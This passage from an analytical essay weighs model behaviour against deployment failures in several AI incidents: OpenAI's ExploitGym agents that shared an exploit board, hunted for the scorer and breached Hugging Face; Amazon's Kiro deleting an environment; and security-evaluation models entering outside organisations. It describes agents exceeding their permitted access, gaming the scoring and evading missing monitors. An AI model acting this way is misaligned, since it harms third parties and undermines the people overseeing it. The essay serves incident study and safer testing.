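Agents running on the internal model seem to have been about twice as likely to attack once they were on the board. The estimate is rough, and the two groups may have started at different times or had different time limits. OpenAI trained both models, so the comparison also wouldn't reveal any fault they share. They may well share one, since agents running on a third OpenAI model gained unauthorised administrator access inside the company on 19 July.

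### The evidence against the way OpenAI ran the test

The July tests lacked several safeguards that OpenAI used elsewhere. The first three in the table belong to the products it offers customers, while the fourth covered much of its own training and internal programming work. OpenAI later estimated what each would have done:

| Safeguard | In the July tests | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
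| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests | Off | Would have flagged the ExploitGym work itself as unsafe |
| Production harness and system prompt | Absent | Can cut attacks on outside systems more than 100-fold |
| Review of risky actions by a second model | Absent | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not used on these tests | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

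OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because a test can't measure how well a model attacks software if they block every attempt. The fair comparison is therefore with a test that gave the agents the same freedom but monitored them and sealed their environment better. A system prompt telling them to leave other systems alone probably wouldn't have interfered with the test either.

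The claim about monitoring has two weaknesses. It concerns the monitoring system that OpenAI was using in August, after improving it with knowledge of the attack, so a monitor from early July might have missed the signs. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and staff had already let earlier warnings pass:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the board |
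| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brought down a shared service, and responders found a serious compromise | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

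The June warning is the most damaging, because the responders had identified both the test and the message board two weeks before the breach. They seem not to have realised what the board meant. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate such behaviour and who can stop a run, which suggests the responders didn't have clear rules. If so, the failure was mostly in doctrine rather than execution. The Patriot crews were in a similar position when they received a warning about "very long" running times that didn't specify a number of hours. OpenAI could allow for hindsight by mixing the June alert with harmless ones and asking responders from elsewhere which runs they would stop.

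The missed warnings may also have made the model worse. According to OpenAI, the internal model was in training while the unauthorised board and internet access existed. If the training rewarded agents for using them, stopping the runs in May would have changed the model as well as the conditions of the July test. Any calculation of shares that assumes neither cause affects the other would then be wrong.

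The agents also had no obvious way to report a problem. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour externally, but none of the agents did either. One noted that there was no user to notify. OpenAI could have provided a reporting channel, but none of these agents looked for one, and some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task.

### Tasks that no model had solved

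None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks supplied the remaining 7%. Task for task, the unsolved ones were therefore over-represented by a factor of about 47:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) = 0.470 / 0.010 = 47

An impossible task could lead an agent to misbehave, because an agent that can't find a permitted solution and has been trained not to give up will try something else. METR found that the agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and that it asked for ideas in its first message.

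The factor of 47 doesn't prove that the unsolved tasks caused the attack. Agents with solvable tasks may have finished early, while the others kept working for days and had more time to write messages. If unsolved tasks kept agents running 47 times as long, the same factor could arise even if both groups wrote messages at the same rate. In that case, limiting working time might have helped as much as removing the tasks.

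An unsolved task also isn't necessarily impossible. METR cites ExploitGym's estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible in the intended way, which would be 269 to 359 tasks rather than 198. OpenAI's scoring checked only whether the agent had the flag, so some impossible tasks may have counted as solved because a model got the flag by other means. The two groups used in the calculation may therefore each contain both possible and impossible tasks.

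Having an unsolved task was also not enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, more than three times the number that used the board.

OpenAI's data on reasoning effort come closer to an experiment, because OpenAI itself set how much reasoning each agent was allowed. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. This is good evidence that long runs contributed, provided agents at every level had similar tasks.

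The agents also kept going because they misunderstood the scoring. Many already had the flag, but they had read ExploitGym's paper and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. METR concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI calls the search for solutions a primary driver. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, though METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. Explaining the scoring to the agents would have removed one motive for the attack, but it would also have revealed that cheating worked.

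### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production harness and system prompt. This is the closest published result to a swap test for this incident, and it suggests that a different setup could have prevented about 99% of the behaviour without changing the model.

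The technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and it is inconsistent about which harness OpenAI used. One passage names ChatGPT's, as does the shorter account, but another names that of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. These are different products, so nobody outside OpenAI could be sure of repeating the right test. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear whether a few lines of instruction alone would have been enough.

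Both accounts refer only to "a model". OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model on 25 July, so the result may come from a different one. If the other model followed instructions better, a new system prompt would have had more effect on it than on the model that led the attack.

A hundredfold drop in the rate also doesn't make a breach a hundred times less likely. Suppose 20,000 agents ran and 700 attacked, a rate of 3.5%. One hundredth of that is 0.035%, or seven agents. If each agent acted independently, the chance that at least one would still attack is 1 − 0.99965²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less than 700, because the attack relied on shared discoveries, but OpenAI would still have needed a secure environment.

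### What the independent investigators could check

METR and Redwood staff spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's response. They couldn't run the internal model and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

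One of the seven questions, added at OpenAI's request, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The independent report therefore supports the claim that impossible tasks played a part. Readers can't use it to confirm that cheating rose during training or that the production setup cuts attacks 100-fold. For both claims, they depend on OpenAI, which is judging its own product, as the Navy's torpedo station did.

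The transcripts were far too long for people to read in six days, so METR analysed them with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and warns that its summaries may be too charitable. They could also err in the other direction, by exaggerating how well the agents worked together.

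### Dividing the Hugging Face failure

The best-supported finding is that the attack required both the model's tendencies and the way OpenAI ran it. When stuck, the model tended to cheat and try forbidden tools, and clear instructions did not stop it. OpenAI ran thousands of copies for long periods on tasks that were sometimes impossible. It did so without the monitoring it used elsewhere, even though its staff had already seen warnings. Either a model that stayed within the limits of its task or a properly sealed test would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

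The evidence most clearly shows that OpenAI should have started by securing the test. Doing so would have protected outsiders from any model, including one with an undiscovered fault. The need for better security doesn't excuse the model's behavior, which would carry over to other settings.

The missing test would compare the internal model with a version trained without the rewards for cheating. OpenAI would run each model twice in a sealed copy of the July test, once with the original setup and once with the production prompt and monitoring. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR recommends the part that varies the training, in which a developer removes parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

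Because agents influence one another, 700 attackers on one message board are statistically closer to one event than to 700, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test with whole groups rather than single agents. OpenAI has already repeated part of the test by accident. Rebuilding the shared service on 6 July erased the agents' first message board, and they had started new ones by the evening of 8 July. The boards therefore seem to be a regular result of combining these models with this setup, though the repeat doesn't show how much each contributed.

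### Amazon's Kiro and the December outage

Kiro is Amazon's AI programming agent. In December 2025 a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer in one of the 39 regions of Amazon's cloud. Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on the cloud. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected the cloud.

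The two explanations can both be true. The newspaper described what the agent did, and Amazon described what allowed it to do so. If both are right, there were four possibilities:

| | Correct permissions | Permissions too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro makes a limited change | No outage | No outage |
| Kiro deletes the environment | The system refuses | Outage |

This is the pattern of the pump with the blocked inlet, where a change on either side would have been enough.

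Amazon's main argument is that the same problem could occur with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. This supports the claim that the wide permissions were necessary for the outage, because the right permissions would have blocked anyone's attempt to delete the environment. But to clear Kiro, Amazon would need to show that another tool or an engineer, given the same job and permissions, probably *would* have caused the outage, not just that they *could* have.

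For example, suppose engineers with overly wide permissions delete the environment in one job out of 1,000, while an agent does so in 50. Amazon's statement would be true, since either could cause an outage, but replacing the agent with an engineer would prevent 98% of the outages. If both deleted it once in 1,000 jobs, the statement would still be true, but replacing the agent would prevent none. An investigator therefore can't use the statement to determine how much the agent's choice mattered.

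"User error" also describes the human part too narrowly. If one engineer broke a clear rule when setting the permissions, the fault lies in execution. If Amazon's normal procedure let an engineer give an agent such permissions without anyone checking, the fault lies in doctrine. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that the earlier procedure relied too much on one person getting the permissions right, though it doesn't prove that the procedure was negligent.

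Whether Kiro was at fault depends on what it was supposed to do. If its specification required it to ask before deleting anything and it did not, the equipment failed. If an engineer switched that requirement off, or read the plan and approved it, much of the fault lies with the people using it. An investigator would need the engineer's request, Kiro's settings, its proposed plan and any approval. Amazon runs the cloud and sells the agent, so it has reason to prefer an explanation in which the agent did nothing unusual.

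The evidence best supports treating the permissions as a necessary cause and attributing them to how Kiro was deployed, but it leaves open how much Kiro itself contributed. Amazon could narrow this down by giving Kiro the original request and permissions 50 or more times in a copy of the environment that nobody depends on. It could then do the same with another agent, and ask a group of engineers to do the job without telling them about the outage. If Kiro deleted the environment much more often than the others, Amazon's claim that the cause was "not AI" would be wrong. If most of the engineers deleted it too, Amazon would have a good case.

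### Evaluations that reached outside organisations

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered the systems of outside organisations during security evaluations. The incidents were attributed to misconfigured tests. Anthropic's exercises, for instance, should have had no internet connection. Google reported that its model stopped.

As with Kiro's permissions, the misconfiguration explains how the harm was possible. A model in a sealed test can't enter a real company, however badly it behaves. But a faulty connection doesn't explain why one model carries on and another stops. If the tests were similar in every way that matters, the difference would have to come from the models or from chance.

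If Google's report rests on a single run, the stop could well have been due to chance. Anthropic's unreleased research model also stopped in its original run, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. A model like that will still give a reassuring result in about one run in 18. One stop is therefore good news for the organisation concerned, but it is very weak evidence about the model.

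A model may also stop for reasons other than restraint, such as getting stuck, running out of time or being blocked by a safeguard in its harness. To credit the model with restraint, an investigator needs to see that it could have continued, had evidence that the target was real, and stopped because of that evidence. Even then, a model that stops after entering a company's systems has behaved worse than one that checks beforehand.

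The incidents that companies disclose are a biased sample too, because a developer has little to disclose when its model notices a faulty connection and leaves it alone. Suppose one company runs 100 misconfigured exercises, and its model enters a real organisation in two of them and carries on both times. Another company runs ten, and its model enters a real organisation in five but always stops soon afterwards. The second model looks more restrained in the disclosed incidents, although it enters real organisations 25 times as often.

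Comparisons of models in the same exercise are better evidence. In Anthropic's simulation of one exercise, replacing Mythos 5 with either of two newer models would have prevented roughly five in eight of the severely harmful actions, so the model mattered even though the test was badly set up. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's security challenge, which also suggests that the model mattered. Closing the connection would have protected outsiders from all of these models, but it would not have made Mythos 5 more careful.

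The division of responsibility also depends on what the model could have recognised. An agent that has good reason to think its target is simulated is in a different position from one that knows it is attacking a company. Anthropic's research model always stopped when told outright in replays that its surroundings were real, but it often failed to infer this from the evidence. Clearer instructions would help, but a developer still has to train the model to take such evidence seriously, because people who misconfigure a test usually don't know it.

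At all three companies, the harm to outsiders would not have happened without the misconfigured tests, which were a failure of deployment practice. Anthropic's model was also at fault, since newer models did less harm in the same exercise. Comparing separate incidents isn't enough to determine how much Meta's and Google's models contributed, or to rank one company's model above another's.

All three companies' models still need to be tested in the same sealed exercise, with an imitation of an outside organisation that a faulty connection seems to expose. An independent body should run each model at least 50 times in a common harness and the same number of times in the harness built for it. It should record whether the model enters the organisation, what evidence it has by then that the target is real, and how many further actions it takes. Publishing the number of runs for each model would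 let readers calculate the rates. If Google's model stopped much more often than the others in both harnesses, Google's report would be evidence of a better model rather than of one lucky run.
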